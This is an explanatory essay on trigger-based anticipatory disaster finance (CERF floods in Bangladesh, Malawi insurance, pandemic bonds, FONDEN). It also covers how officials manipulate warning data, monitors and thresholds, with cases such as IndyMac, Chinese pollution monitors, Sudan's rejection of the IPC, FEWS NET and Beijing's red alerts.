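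There is better evidence for defensive behaviour, though it comes from medicine. Active-duty American soldiers can't sue over their treatment in military hospitals. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that doctors' immunity from these lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5 percent, without measurable harm to their health. Doctors who could be sued seem to have given somewhat more care than their patients needed. Officials who fear prosecution might likewise issue more warnings than the public needs.

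An Italian case illustrates how convictions can affect experts. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for reassuring people before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed about 300. An appeals court cleared the scientists two years later and reduced the official's sentence. In early 2013, after the convictions, a warning of a possible earthquake in Tuscany led thousands to spend a night outdoors, but no large earthquake followed. Some Italians blamed the L'Aquila verdict for the caution, though a single false alarm can't show that the warning was unreasonable.

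Liability can also discourage officials from finding out about a danger. If a flood study makes a town liable for the floods it predicts, the mayor may prefer not to commission it. In *Norton*, the Supreme Court warned that enforcing every promise in an agency's plans would lead to "much vaguer plans". The European rule about what officials "ought to have known" reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, because ignorance is not always a defence. It works less well for new models, since a court is unlikely to blame a town for not buying a forecast that few other towns have.

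A legislature could limit these side effects by requiring risk assessments, as the Philippine law does, so that officials can't avoid a duty by not asking for a forecast. It could also protect officials from personal liability if they follow the protocol, or if they depart from it because of recorded evidence that the warning is wrong. The mayor would then have no legal reason to evacuate when the forecast is below the trigger, but could still be prosecuted for ignoring a warning to keep the market open.

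The government may have to compensate victims even when an individual is at fault. In Spain, a public body can be liable for damage caused by crimes its officials commit in the course of their duties, as a back-up to the officials' own liability (TodoAlicante, 2025). This makes victims more likely to be paid, and a large award gives the treasury a reason to fund better warnings. But individual officials are deterred less when the government pays, as a Spanish ministry had to do for an error in VioGén.

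## Paying for the response before the warning comes

Suppose the law requires the mayor of the river town to evacuate it when the chance of flooding reaches 60 percent, but the town has no money for buses. The mayor has to ask the treasury, so the evacuation depends on a treasury official who has no duty to act on forecasts and may well prefer to wait for proof of damage.

Relief agencies face a similar delay when they assess the damage before asking donors for money. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that cash from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) reached families in Bangladesh 100 days after the 2019 floods peaked.

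Pre-arranged finance avoids this delay because the donor or treasury decides months earlier to spend the money, before anyone knows which river will flood. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* lists the main forms as insurance, budget reserves, loans agreed in advance and funds for early action.

### One flood, step by step

CERF's first flood scheme in Bangladesh shows how this works. The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan for the Jamuna River, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), on 26 June 2020. GloFAS, the European system that Nigeria's scheme later used, estimated the chance of a severe flood ten days ahead, and Bangladesh's flood centre predicted the water level five days ahead. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checked both forecasts twice a day.

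| Step | Rule | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness trigger | More than a 50% chance that the flow at the Bahadurabad gauge will pass 100,000 cubic metres a second, a level expected about once in five years | Met on 4 July |
| Release of funds | CERF sends approval letters prepared in advance; agencies may spend only on preparation | Confirmed within four hours |
| Activation trigger | Water forecast to reach 20.35 metres, which is 0.85 metres above the official danger level | Met on 11 July |
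| Delivery | Agencies send cash and distribute supplies | First cash on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak |

The plan set aside $4.25 million for WFP, $500,000 for the UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO, and about $589,000 for the UN population fund, UNFPA. WFP would send each family 4,500 taka (about $53) by phone, FAO would protect livestock and seeds, and UNFPA would hand out hygiene and reproductive health supplies. If the river never met the second trigger, the agencies had to return any money they had not spent by the end of the season.

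In past data, the readiness and activation triggers both fired in 40 percent of cases, and the readiness trigger fired alone in 30 percent. In the other 30 percent, the activation trigger fired without a readiness trigger before it, which would have left the Red Crescent too little time to register families for its own share of the cash.

In 2020 the money went out quickly, but many families never got it. The plan called for WFP to pay 55,500 households. WFP targeted 40,000, reached 38,000 by phone and paid 23,434. It had time to contract only one mobile payment company, bKash, and couldn't pay people whose bKash accounts were inactive or who used a competitor. Checking the accounts in the spring would have been a small expense compared with the harm of missing those families in July.

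### Who can still stop the payment

Once the forecast crossed the trigger, payment went ahead unless the Resident Coordinator, the UN's most senior official in Bangladesh, paused the scheme. Scott (2023), in *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?*, found that nearly everyone involved liked this arrangement. There had been near misses in 2021 and 2022, and most thought it useful for someone local to check the trigger. Only one interviewee argued strongly for a purely automatic rule.

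Scott warns that the pause could let politics influence the decision, and recommends written rules on who may use it, what information they should base the decision on, and whom they should consult first. But the report also suggests consulting the government on whether to pause, because governments are more likely to support a scheme they have some control over. That could win the scheme a larger budget, but it risks giving ministers a say in whether a particular district gets paid.

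CERF's scheme for cyclones in Bangladesh leaves less to decide. Under OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025), CERF pays the full amount at the readiness trigger, and agencies can start all activities at the second trigger without further approval. Before Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, CERF's scheme in Cuba went into action within four minutes of its thresholds being met.

The money can also run out before a forecast arrives. The 2020 plan guaranteed only one payment in two years, so CERF would have had to decide whether to pay for a second severe flood in that period. CERF itself depends on what governments choose to give it each year.

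### How much money is ready

Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Action in 2024* counts 154 active schemes with $248 million agreed in advance. Agencies released $111 million that year and reached 17 million people. The amount released was twice the 2022 total but well below the $198 million of 2023, perhaps because more of the 2024 payments were small.

In 2025 the number of schemes rose to 262 and the money released rose to almost $120 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). The fall from 17 million people to 9.6 million may be partly due to how people were counted, since the later figure seems to leave out those who received only a warning. There is no global total for 2026 yet. In Bangladesh alone, agencies have set aside more than $20 million for 26 schemes this year, according to the United Nations in Bangladesh (2026).

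These sums are a small share of humanitarian funding, which fell from $37 billion in 2024 to $20.5 billion in 2025, according to Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025*. Early action's share rose from about 0.3 percent to about 0.6 percent, mostly because the total shrank. Research cited by Development Initiatives found that about a fifth of humanitarian needs come from highly predictable shocks.

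The cuts also threaten early action. Twenty-six organisations answered a survey for Anticipation Hub's *The impacts of humanitarian funding cuts on anticipatory action*. The smaller ones were in more trouble, and some had frozen their work. One had no confirmed money for 2026 to build and maintain its systems. Aid workers call this "build" money, while "fuel" money pays for the action itself. A fund that pays only for fuel, as CERF does, relies on others to keep the lists of families and phone accounts up to date.

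CERF (2025) reports that its commitments to early action grew from about $48 million in 2020 to $125 million in 2025, while its yearly income fell from $624 million to a projected $410 million. The fund doesn't need to hold the full $125 million in cash, because each scheme should pay out only once every three to five years. Payouts should therefore average between $25 million and $42 million a year, and by mid-November 2025 CERF had paid out $38 million.

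That calculation works only if the disasters are spread over different years. A strong El Niño can bring drought or floods to many countries at once, and if every scheme paid out in the same year, the bill would be about 30 percent of CERF's income. OCHA, the UN office that runs the fund, has hired a broker to look into insuring against such a year.

### What early cash achieved

Pople and colleagues studied the families in the 2020 Bangladesh scheme. The cash was not assigned at random, but the researchers could compare families who received it with families on the same lists who got nothing because they had no working bKash account.

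Three months after the payment, children in the families that got cash were 5 percent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7 percent higher life satisfaction. In a later survey of some of the families, those that got cash were 62 percent less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood. They were also more likely to have bought food and to have moved relatives and animals to safety. WFP had not told them that a flood was coming, but some may have taken the sudden payment as a warning.

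People with a working bKash account may differ from people without one, and the researchers had no earlier data on income or assets to check this. The study is fairly good evidence that money before a flood helps, but because it compares cash with no cash, it can't show that the same money would have helped less a month later.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), a newer randomised trial, tests the timing directly. It assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive payments either early or late, with the same sum for both groups within each country. In Bangladesh in July 2024, early families got $41 two days before the flood peak, and late families got it about a month after. In Nepal in October 2022, the sum was $115 and the late group waited about six weeks. Most early families in Nepal also got the money after the peak, though usually within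 two weeks.

The first survey took place when only the early families had been paid. They scored 2.4 percent higher than the late families on a measure of diet and were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet. They were also somewhat less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. Once the late families had been paid, the two groups looked the same, and they still did at the final survey.

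Early cash therefore made people better off for about a month and left them no worse off afterwards. This modest benefit came from paying people sooner, since the amount was the same. It may be larger in practice, because ordinary relief in these countries often takes two to three months to arrive. But Christian and colleagues found no effect on assets, migration or earnings outside farming. CERF repeats an FAO estimate that a dollar of early action saves up to seven dollars, but this trial's results don't come close to confirming it.

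A randomised trial in north-eastern Nigeria found more lasting changes. The International Rescue Committee, which ran the trial with a food policy institute, says families paid before the flood invested more in productive assets and did more to prepare than families paid after the peak. Its *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* reports that food security improved in both groups. The payments were large, which may be why families could invest some of the money.

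None of this shows how much a government loses when the forecast picks the wrong place. In the trial in Nepal and Bangladesh, the researchers chose both groups of families before the flood, so late payment didn't have its usual advantage in finding the people who were actually hit. Suppose a town can pay 1,000 families. If it relies on the forecast, it might pay 700 who are then flooded and 300 who stay dry, whereas if it waits for inspections, it might pay 950 who were flooded. The town has to decide whether helping 700 in time is better than helping 950 two months late.

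### Malawi's drought insurance

Those 300 dry families, and the flooded ones who got nothing, are examples of basis risk. A more costly example occurred in Malawi, which had paid about $4.7 million for up to $30 million of drought insurance for the 2015–16 season from African Risk Capacity, a scheme set up by the African Union.

The insurer's model used satellite rainfall data to estimate how much water the maize crop had received at each stage of growth. It then used this to estimate how many people would go short of food and what helping them would cost. The insurer would pay Malawi if the estimated cost passed a level set in the contract.

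The rains failed, and in April 2016 the president declared a state of disaster. More than 6.5 million people needed food aid, but the model's estimate of the number affected was about 21,000, too low to trigger a payout.

Experts investigating the discrepancy found that the model was set up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to ripen, but many farmers had switched to a variety that takes about 90. Faster-ripening maize needs water at different times, so a dry spell that was harmless in the model could ruin the real crop. With the right variety entered, the model showed a serious drought, and the insurer agreed to pay $8.1 million.

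The money arrived in January 2017, about nine months after the declaration, and came to little more than a dollar for each person in need. The charity ActionAid concluded in *The Wrong Model for Resilience* (2017) that Malawi should have spent the premium on something else. That seems too sweeping as a verdict on insurance, because a survey of farmers could have caught the fault before the season began. But Malawi had signed a contract that depended on an assumption about seeds, and apparently nobody had checked it against what farmers were planting.

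### The World Bank's pandemic facility

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. The facility failed to pay early because its conditions were so strict. Investors bought bonds that paid high interest, but in a severe outbreak they would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. Together with related contracts, the bonds provided $425 million of cover. Donors, mainly Japan and Germany, paid for it.

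For Ebola, the contract would pay only after at least 250 deaths in one country and at least 20 in another. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a handful in Uganda, so the insurance never paid, though a separate cash fund within the facility did send money. The second-country condition made some sense for a scheme meant to cover international epidemics, but it made a payout less likely if the outbreak was contained within Congo.

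Before the facility paid out for a coronavirus, at least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and cases had to be growing fast enough in the countries it covered. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak didn't meet the last condition until 31 March, and calculating and confirming the result took until mid-April. The facility then paid about $196 million to 64 of the world's poorest countries.

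The investors had reason to want these conditions, because they needed the outbreaks that triggered payment to be rare and easy to verify. A looser trigger would also have cost the donors more. The facility did eventually pay for the kind of disaster it was designed for. But an outbreak is cheapest to stop in its first weeks, and the contract ruled out any payment for the first 12 weeks. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second version of the facility.

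### Making up for a missed trigger

A backup trigger can release the money when the forecast has missed a disaster. In the Bangladesh cyclone scheme, if a storm stays below the forecast triggers but causes severe harm in the target districts, agencies may still spend all the money. The help comes after landfall, but agencies don't have to raise new funds first.

CERF has also improvised this. In November 2024, Typhoon Man-yi set off the readiness trigger in the Philippines, but did not set off the second trigger in time to act. CERF and the agencies instead used the $7 million they had ready for relief after the storm, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. When Cyclone Remal did not meet CERF's trigger in Bangladesh the same year, plans written for early action helped halve the usual time to release relief money.

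Expert review slowly corrected the mistake in Malawi, but it also weakens one of the main advantages of a fixed trigger, because every government refused a payout now has a reason to ask for a review. An insurer can limit this by agreeing beforehand what counts as evidence, such as a survey of the crops in the ground, and by setting a deadline of a few weeks. Better still, someone could do the survey at planting time, before anyone knows who would gain from the result.

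A government can also use different sources of money for disasters of different sizes. Suppose the river town has a $1 million flood every other year, a $5 million flood every ten years and a $40 million flood every fifty. It could pay for the small ones from a reserve and borrow for the medium-sized ones under a loan agreed in advance. It could insure against the largest, which cost an average of $800,000 a year, for perhaps $1.2 million a year. If the insurer's model then failed as Malawi's did, the town would at least have the reserve and the loan to start with.

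Layers don't help with a hazard that none of them covers. In 2022 a flash flood struck north-eastern Bangladesh, but CERF's flood scheme covered only river floods elsewhere. Scott found that aid workers with supplies and plans ready were frustrated that they couldn't use the scheme's money, and many wanted to be able to move it to where it was needed. CERF sent other relief funds. Letting agencies move the money would have reduced basis risk in that flood. But it would also have brought back the argument over who gets paid, and the money might have been gone the next time the Jamuna flooded.

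### Protecting the money from later budgets

Money that sits unused through several dry years is tempting to a finance minister. Governments can protect it in several ways, but a later government can get around all of them.

| Device | What protects the money | How a later government can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | A separate account that carries over from year to year | Abolish the fund, or stop paying in |
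| Insurance | A contract that obliges the insurer to pay | Stop paying the premium |
| Loan agreed in advance | A lender's commitment | Let the agreement lapse, or decline to borrow |
| Standing appropriation | A law that allows the spending each year without a new vote | Amend or suspend the law |

Mexico's FONDEN was one of the best-known trust funds. The law required the government to budget at least 0.4 percent of federal spending each year for FONDEN and related funds, and FONDEN released money when measurements such as rainfall confirmed a disaster. The economists Alejandro del Valle, Alain de Janvry and Elisabeth Sadoulet compared municipalities whose rainfall was just above the threshold for funding with those just below it. They found that access to the fund raised local economic activity by 2 to 4 percent in the following year. This is evidence for paying by rule, although FONDEN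 paid only after disasters.

In 2020 Mexico's Congress abolished FONDEN's trust along with more than a hundred others. The fund had good results and legal status, but the majority wanted the money. The government said the trusts were opaque and invited corruption. It still budgets money for disasters, but unspent money no longer builds up for a bad year.

Insurance is harder to raid because the insurer holds the money, but the yearly premium is a weak point. A mayor who has paid $1.2 million a year through five dry years has spent $6 million with nothing to show voters, and can save the next payment by not renewing. A multi-year contract would at least keep the cover in place past the next election.

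A loan agreed in advance costs little until the town uses it, but the town then has to pay it back. The World Bank's standby loans for disasters also typically require the government to declare an emergency first. This requirement makes them poorly suited to funding action on a forecast, and it returns the decision to the politicians whom the protocol was supposed to bind.

A standing appropriation avoids the annual vote. The federal contribution to Medicare, for example, rises automatically with the cost of doctors and drugs. That funding survives partly because millions of patients would notice if it stopped. A fund for a flood that hasn't happened would lack this protection, since few people would notice a cut.

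Sometimes a later government is right to take money from the reserve. Holding $10 million costs the town $400,000 a year if it could otherwise earn or save 4 percent on that money, and a hospital may need it more. A reasonable rule would allow the withdrawal but require a public vote and a repayment date.

### Auditors and spending before the damage

Officials who have disaster money may still be afraid to spend it before the disaster. Philippine local governments must set aside at least 5 percent of their regular revenue for disasters and keep 30 percent of that for quick response. Until the 2025 Act allowed spending on a forecast, they normally needed a declared state of calamity to use the quick-response share. Officials who approve a payment that auditors later disallow may have to repay it themselves, so a careful treasurer would wait for the declaration.

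UN agencies run a similar risk. In 2022 FAO expected the Jamuna to meet CERF's trigger and bought animal feed early, because feed spoils and can't be stockpiled. The river didn't meet the trigger, so CERF didn't reimburse FAO. FAO could absorb the loss, but Scott points out that a small local charity might not be able to, and might stay out of such schemes.

These rules make misuse easier to catch, because after a flood an auditor can visit a damaged house and ask whether the family got its money. If payments were allowed earlier, a mayor could hand out cash to supporters and claim that bad weather was coming. But an auditor can check an early payment too, by confirming that the forecast crossed the trigger, that the families were on a list drawn up beforehand and that the money reached their accounts. If all three conditions are met, the law should treat the payment as properly spent whether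 or not a flood follows. It should also let agencies spend a limited sum on preparation, such as FAO's animal feed, before the final trigger is reached.

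## Political pressure on the data, the model and the threshold

An auditor can confirm that a flood forecast crossed the trigger before a town spent money, but still has to trust the forecast. A mayor who must evacuate when the forecast probability of a flood reaches 60 percent, but doesn't want to, could leave the upstream gauge unrepaired, switch to a model that gives lower probabilities, persuade the council to raise the trigger to 70 percent, or stop paying for forecasts.

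Critics of mandates argue that binding the response only moves political discretion to the data, the model and the threshold. If so, a mandate could make matters worse, because residents can see a mayor refuse to evacuate, but few will notice a gauge that nobody repaired. One test of this argument is whether officials tamper most where the numbers have the most serious consequences for them.

### IndyMac's backdated capital

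IndyMac, a Californian savings bank, needed a risk-based capital ratio of 10 percent to count as well capitalized. Just below that level, it would have needed permission from the deposit insurer, the FDIC, to accept brokered deposits, which brokers collect from investors and place with banks. Prompt corrective action would not yet have restricted it. In spring 2008 its auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed accounting corrections that would have put its ratio below 10 percent as of 31 March.

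The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes how IndyMac avoided this. On a 9 May conference call with the auditor and a regional director of the bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), IndyMac's chief executive asked whether new money from its parent company could count as capital on 31 March. The director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to stay above the threshold. The OTS closed the bank two months later, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $10.7 billion.

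Only the FDIC could waive the restriction on brokered deposits, but the OTS director could approve a change to the number that triggered the restriction. The inspector general found backdating at five other savings banks too. A senior OTS official had ordered the backdating at one, and the OTS let it stand at three others.

The $18 million doesn't explain a $10.7 billion loss, and the parent company did have about $18 million in cash on 31 March. But the backdating also misled the FDIC. According to ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*, the OTS told the FDIC that IndyMac held a promissory note for the money, and the FDIC learned only after the failure that no such note existed.

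### Pollution monitors that miss the worst days

Six savings banks are too few to show whether officials tamper more when a trigger obliges them to act. Air pollution monitors provide a better test because there are many more of them.

American states measure their own air, and counties that breach federal standards have to make expensive cuts in emissions. Federal regulators usually let a monitor miss up to 25 percent of its scheduled readings each quarter, and they ignore the missing days. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors stop working on days when local governments have forecast bad air and issued a public alert. One monitor in Jersey City normally produced 88 percent of its scheduled readings, but that share fell by about a third on alert days.

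The researchers then tested 1,359 monitors across the country, comparing each one's record around real alerts with its record around randomly chosen dates. With that many tests, a 5 percent standard of significance would wrongly flag about 68 monitors, so they also corrected for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor in a county that already breached the standards was 64 percent more likely to look suspicious than one elsewhere in the same state.

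Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency suggested an innocent explanation, that local agencies take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors would then have missed the episode because of the maintenance. Maintenance also doesn't easily explain the difference between counties. Still, most of the monitors showed no such pattern.

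City leaders in China have a personal incentive to lower pollution readings, because their promotion depends partly on air quality. Some cities sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed gauze into the samplers, sometimes taking it out when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six outside firms and paid the firms itself so that they wouldn't depend on the cities.

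In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that cities began giving other contracts to the firm that ran their air-pollution monitors. The chance that a city had done so rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. There was no change in cities whose leaders were 58 or over and too close to retirement for promotion. After the contracts, the stations reported cleaner air, but satellites detected no improvement. Officials also took fewer enforcement actions against polluters near the stations.

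Both studies fit the critics' prediction. Officials with more to lose from a bad reading were more likely to produce suspicious data, and in China false readings seem to have led to less action against pollution.

Officials can also lower a pollution reading without falsifying it. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study places in the United States where monitors run only every sixth day, and found that the air was worse on the other five. Cities also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days. If a trigger relied on such monitors, a city could avoid the required response by cleaning its air one day in six.

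### Governments that reject a famine finding

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a UN-backed system for judging how severe a hunger crisis is. Analysts classify an area as in famine when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger and related disease. The result depends on experts' judgement as well as data, but a government that dislikes it can attack it much as it could attack a model's output.

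On 23 December 2024, Sudan's agriculture minister suspended the country's participation in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) in a letter accusing it of unreliable reports that "undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity", according to The Japan Times (2024). The IPC published its report the next day, finding famine in five areas. JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024) reports that the government called the analysis speculative, complained of a lack of field data and said the IPC should have consulted a government team before publishing.

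Sudan's government may have had a genuine technical complaint, but its response looks more like a political override. Data are hard to collect in a war, and a lack of field data would be a good reason to doubt the famine finding, but the IPC had classified famine only where it had reliable data. Withdrawing from the system did nothing to fill the gaps, and national dignity has no bearing on how many people are starving. The government's response didn't prevent later findings either. NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) reports a further famine declaration in Sudan in November 2025.

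Ethiopia expelled the IPC in 2021, after the UN warned of a man-made famine. Alex de Waal, who studies famine at Tufts University, said in GBH's *In 1985 famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan* (2025) that the IPC relies on host governments, and that a government can therefore easily conceal a famine by manipulating the information UN agencies receive.

No law required donors or the Sudanese government to act on the famine finding, but donors often treat such a finding as a reason to pay, as they did in Somalia in 2011. Governments therefore have reasons to suppress a warning even without a mandate, so leaving officials free to ignore warnings wouldn't keep politics out of the data. A mandate would, however, give officials another reason to interfere.

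### The famine network that went offline

FEWS NET, the network that warned of the 2011 Somali famine, forecasts hunger about eight months ahead in more than 20 countries. The US government created it in 1985 and pays contractors to run it. De Waal considers it essential even where the IPC works, because it doesn't depend on host governments.

The famine warning system FEWS NET went offline in late January 2025, when President Donald Trump halted most foreign aid. Parts of it returned from mid-April, and its website was back at the end of June. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that its management was moving from USAID to the State Department. FEWS NET described the shutdown as a "brief pause" and promised to restore full coverage in the following months, but Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces 'large gap' after US aid cuts* found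 it still working at reduced capacity after its return.

Full coverage didn't last. According to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), the network has not reported on Gaza since autumn 2025, and in August 2026 it left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its regular outlook. On 31 August, after public criticism, the State Department said reporting on those three countries would resume in September.

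In November, Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* (2026) cited six people who said more than half of the network's field workers would lose their jobs by the end of the year and reporting would stop. The State Department said it did not intend to close the network. Rebuilding it would be slow, because a new employee needs about six months of training, according to GBH. The network recovered quickly in 2025 partly because many experienced staff came back.

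The 2025 shutdown probably wasn't aimed at the warnings, since the government was stopping nearly all foreign aid at the time. The omissions in 2026 are more suspicious because the United States had cut aid to all three countries. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former American aid official who now leads Refugees International, said continued reporting would have meant the government "documenting the damage of their own decisions". The State Department said coverage had always changed with need, access, cost and "policy priorities". But need was not falling in Somalia, where about 6.5 million people were short of food.

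Losing a warning also does less harm when nobody can respond to it. Daniel Maxwell, a food security expert who helps review famine findings for the IPC, told CNN in early 2025 that the freeze on food aid was at first hurting people more than the loss of the network. But without forecasts, whatever aid remained would be harder to send where it was needed.

### Beijing's red alert

A government can change the trigger without altering the data. Beijing issued only an amber alert during five days of heavy smog in late November 2015. After the environment ministry criticised the city, it issued its first red alert on 7 December, closing schools, halting outdoor construction and taking half the cars off the road. Two months later, the city announced that it would change the trigger.

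The old rule required a red alert when the air quality index was likely to exceed 200 for at least three days. China Daily's *Beijing to raise threshold for issuing air pollution 'red alerts'* (2016) reports that the new rule requires one when the index is forecast to exceed 500 for one day, 300 for two days in a row or 200 for four. The table applies both rules to four forecasts.

| Forecast | Old rule | New rule |
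|---|---|---|
| 250 for three days | Red alert | No red alert |
| 250 for four days | Red alert | Red alert |
| 350 for two days | No red alert | Red alert |
| 550 for one day | No red alert | Red alert |

Beijing raised the trigger for moderately long smog but lowered it for short, severe smog, which most headlines missed. The change may still have been an attempt to avoid the cost of alerts. Ma Jun, an environmental researcher in the city, said the old rule would have meant several red alerts a year at a "high social and economic cost", according to IFLScience's *Beijing Ups Air Pollution Red Alert Threshold*.

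The official explanation for raising the red-alert threshold was that Beijing, Tianjin and four cities in Hebei province needed a common standard, as Asia Today's *Beijing to raise "red alert" pollution threshold* (2016) reports. The lack of one was a real problem. Ma (2016) explains in *Beijing issues first smog red alert for 2016* that cities were reluctant to act alone, because they would bear the burden of restrictions while smog blew in from their neighbours. But the cities could have adopted a common standard without raising the threshold.

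Later changes weaken the case that the reform was evasion. The ministry began telling cities to base their alerts on the worst case in the forecast, which made it harder for them to delay in the hope that wind would clear the smog. In November 2016 Beijing revised its system again to allow a red alert when readings exceeded 500, which Caixin's *Beijing Sets New Rules to Automatically Trigger 'Red' Smog Warnings* (2016) interprets as a response to public criticism. The next month, the city issued a red alert in advance for the first time, while the sky was still blue.

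Under the cost-loss rule, cost is a legitimate reason to raise a trigger. But to justify raising its trigger, Beijing needed to show that three days of smog at 250 did too little harm to warrant closing schools and stopping traffic, and a desire for consistency doesn't establish that.

### When changing a trigger makes sense

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a better explanation for changing its COVID-19 measure in February 2022. The old measure used cases and positive tests, while the new one used cases, hospital admissions and the share of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. The share of American counties where the CDC recommended indoor masks fell from about 95 percent to 37 percent, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Leading from Behind*.

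The CDC's *Your COVID-19 Community Level* (2022) explains that vaccines, better treatments and growing immunity had changed the danger from the virus. According to Bilinski (2023), the old measure no longer predicted severe illness well, and the CDC chose the new indicators because they correlated with intensive care use and deaths three weeks later. Outsiders could test that claim against later deaths.

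The timing still made critics suspicious. World Health Network, an advocacy group, pointed out that the change came days before the President's State of the Union address, and objected that hospital admissions are a late indicator. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another advocacy group, complained that the CDC had acted too slowly, since many states had already dropped their mask rules.

Hospital admissions rise after infections but before deaths, so the choice of measure depends on which harm the government wants to prevent. A study summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *The CDC implements a community level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy* found that it is still difficult to choose such measures and the rules attached to them. The CDC's change looks sound if the aim was to limit severe illness, but it was a step backwards for anyone mainly concerned with avoiding infection.

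### Protecting the warning from interference

Publishing raw readings and forecasts as soon as a computer produces them gives officials less time to alter them. It also lets people protect themselves when officials don't act. China began publishing readings from more than 1,400 pollution stations in 2013, and research described by Gunn (2020) found that residents bought air purifiers and put off going out when the air was bad. Energy Bulletin summarises a study which found that automated monitoring also made the readings more accurate. But immediate publication doesn't stop someone from falsifying the readings by stuffing a sampler with gauze. Unchecked flood forecasts will also include errors from broken gauges, so the agency should publish any correction beside the original number.

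An independent operator helps only if the officials it monitors have nothing else to offer it. The Chinese monitoring firms had national contracts and central funding, yet Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in the cities that gave their firm other work. The obvious remedy is to ban such contracts, but the researchers suggest that China may have avoided a ban because it would have deterred firms from bidding to run the monitors.

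A second source can expose tampering with the first, as satellites did in China, though satellites are less precise than monitors on the ground. A second source can also fill gaps. Mu and colleagues could estimate only 39 percent of missing American readings from nearby monitors, while a model based partly on satellite data covered every day. The second source needs its own data and funding. The FDIC couldn't correct the OTS's figure for IndyMac because it got that figure from the OTS, and when FEWS NET went offline in 2025, Ethiopia's other warning system was unavailable too.

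A protocol should also specify what happens when no forecast arrives. If a missing forecast counts as being below the trigger, officials can easily avoid acting by closing the forecasting office. The law could instead require the cheap first steps whenever the forecast is missing for more than a day, and require confirmation from a second source before an evacuation. An accidental breakdown would then lead officials to put bus drivers on call, but not to evacuate the town.

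Changes to the trigger should require public notice, reasons and a test on past events. Otherwise, a mayor could raise a flood trigger while the river is rising. But requiring notice can also delay a good revision, which in a pandemic might keep people under restrictions they no longer need. For floods, a town could lower the trigger immediately but wait until the next flood season to raise it.

A log of overrides should cover the data and the model as well as the final decision. It should record who changed a reading, excluded a gauge or installed a new version of the model, and why. At IndyMac, the OTS director approved the backdating without obtaining supporting documents, and investigators learned of it from the auditor's note of the call. If software writes the log automatically, officials can't easily hide a changed number, though they can still leave out conversations.

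Someone outside the agency then has to read the log. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) was compulsory only because the bank had failed, but checks could have started earlier. When the Office of Thrift Supervision eventually searched a year of amended financial reports, it found 241 that changed a bank's capital, including 82 that raised it. It also found five more cases of backdating. It then planned an automatic check to flag such changes and require the bank to explain them.

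An auditor who defers to the regulator adds little protection. Ernst & Young accepted the backdating solely because the OTS had approved it. Criminal penalties also deter tampering, but they need to cover tampering meant to prevent a declaration as well as tampering meant to justify one. The Philippine Act penalises manipulated assessments only when they support an improper declaration.

### What voters can still decide

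The main democratic objection to these safeguards is that they also protect the errors and value judgments built into a model from voters. Someone has to decide whether a week of closed schools is worth fewer asthma attacks, or whether a pandemic measure should track infections or deaths. If an independent agency makes those choices and politicians can't interfere, voters have nobody to remove when they disagree. An elected government may also have good reasons to move money from famine forecasts to something else.

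The objection is strongest when a technical choice contains a hidden choice about values, as with the CDC's measure. It is weaker when officials alter a reading. Voters can reasonably decide how much capital a bank should hold, but whether money arrived in March or May is a question of fact. The objection also does little to defend Sudan's military-dominated government, which had no electoral mandate.

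Defenders of binding rules reply that elected bodies can make the value choices in advance. A town council could vote on which harms count, how many false alarms it will accept and who pays for them, and leave forecasters to calculate the probability. The council could change these choices only by a public vote that applied to later floods. Voters could hold the council responsible for the trigger, and the forecasters would be responsible only for the accuracy of the probability.

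This division works less well when the model changes, because a new version may reach the same trigger more often. The council would need a plain estimate of how many evacuations to expect under each version, and a chance to reconsider the trigger before the new version takes effect. Residents who think the model is wrong about their street also need a way to submit evidence to an agency that must answer them by a deadline.

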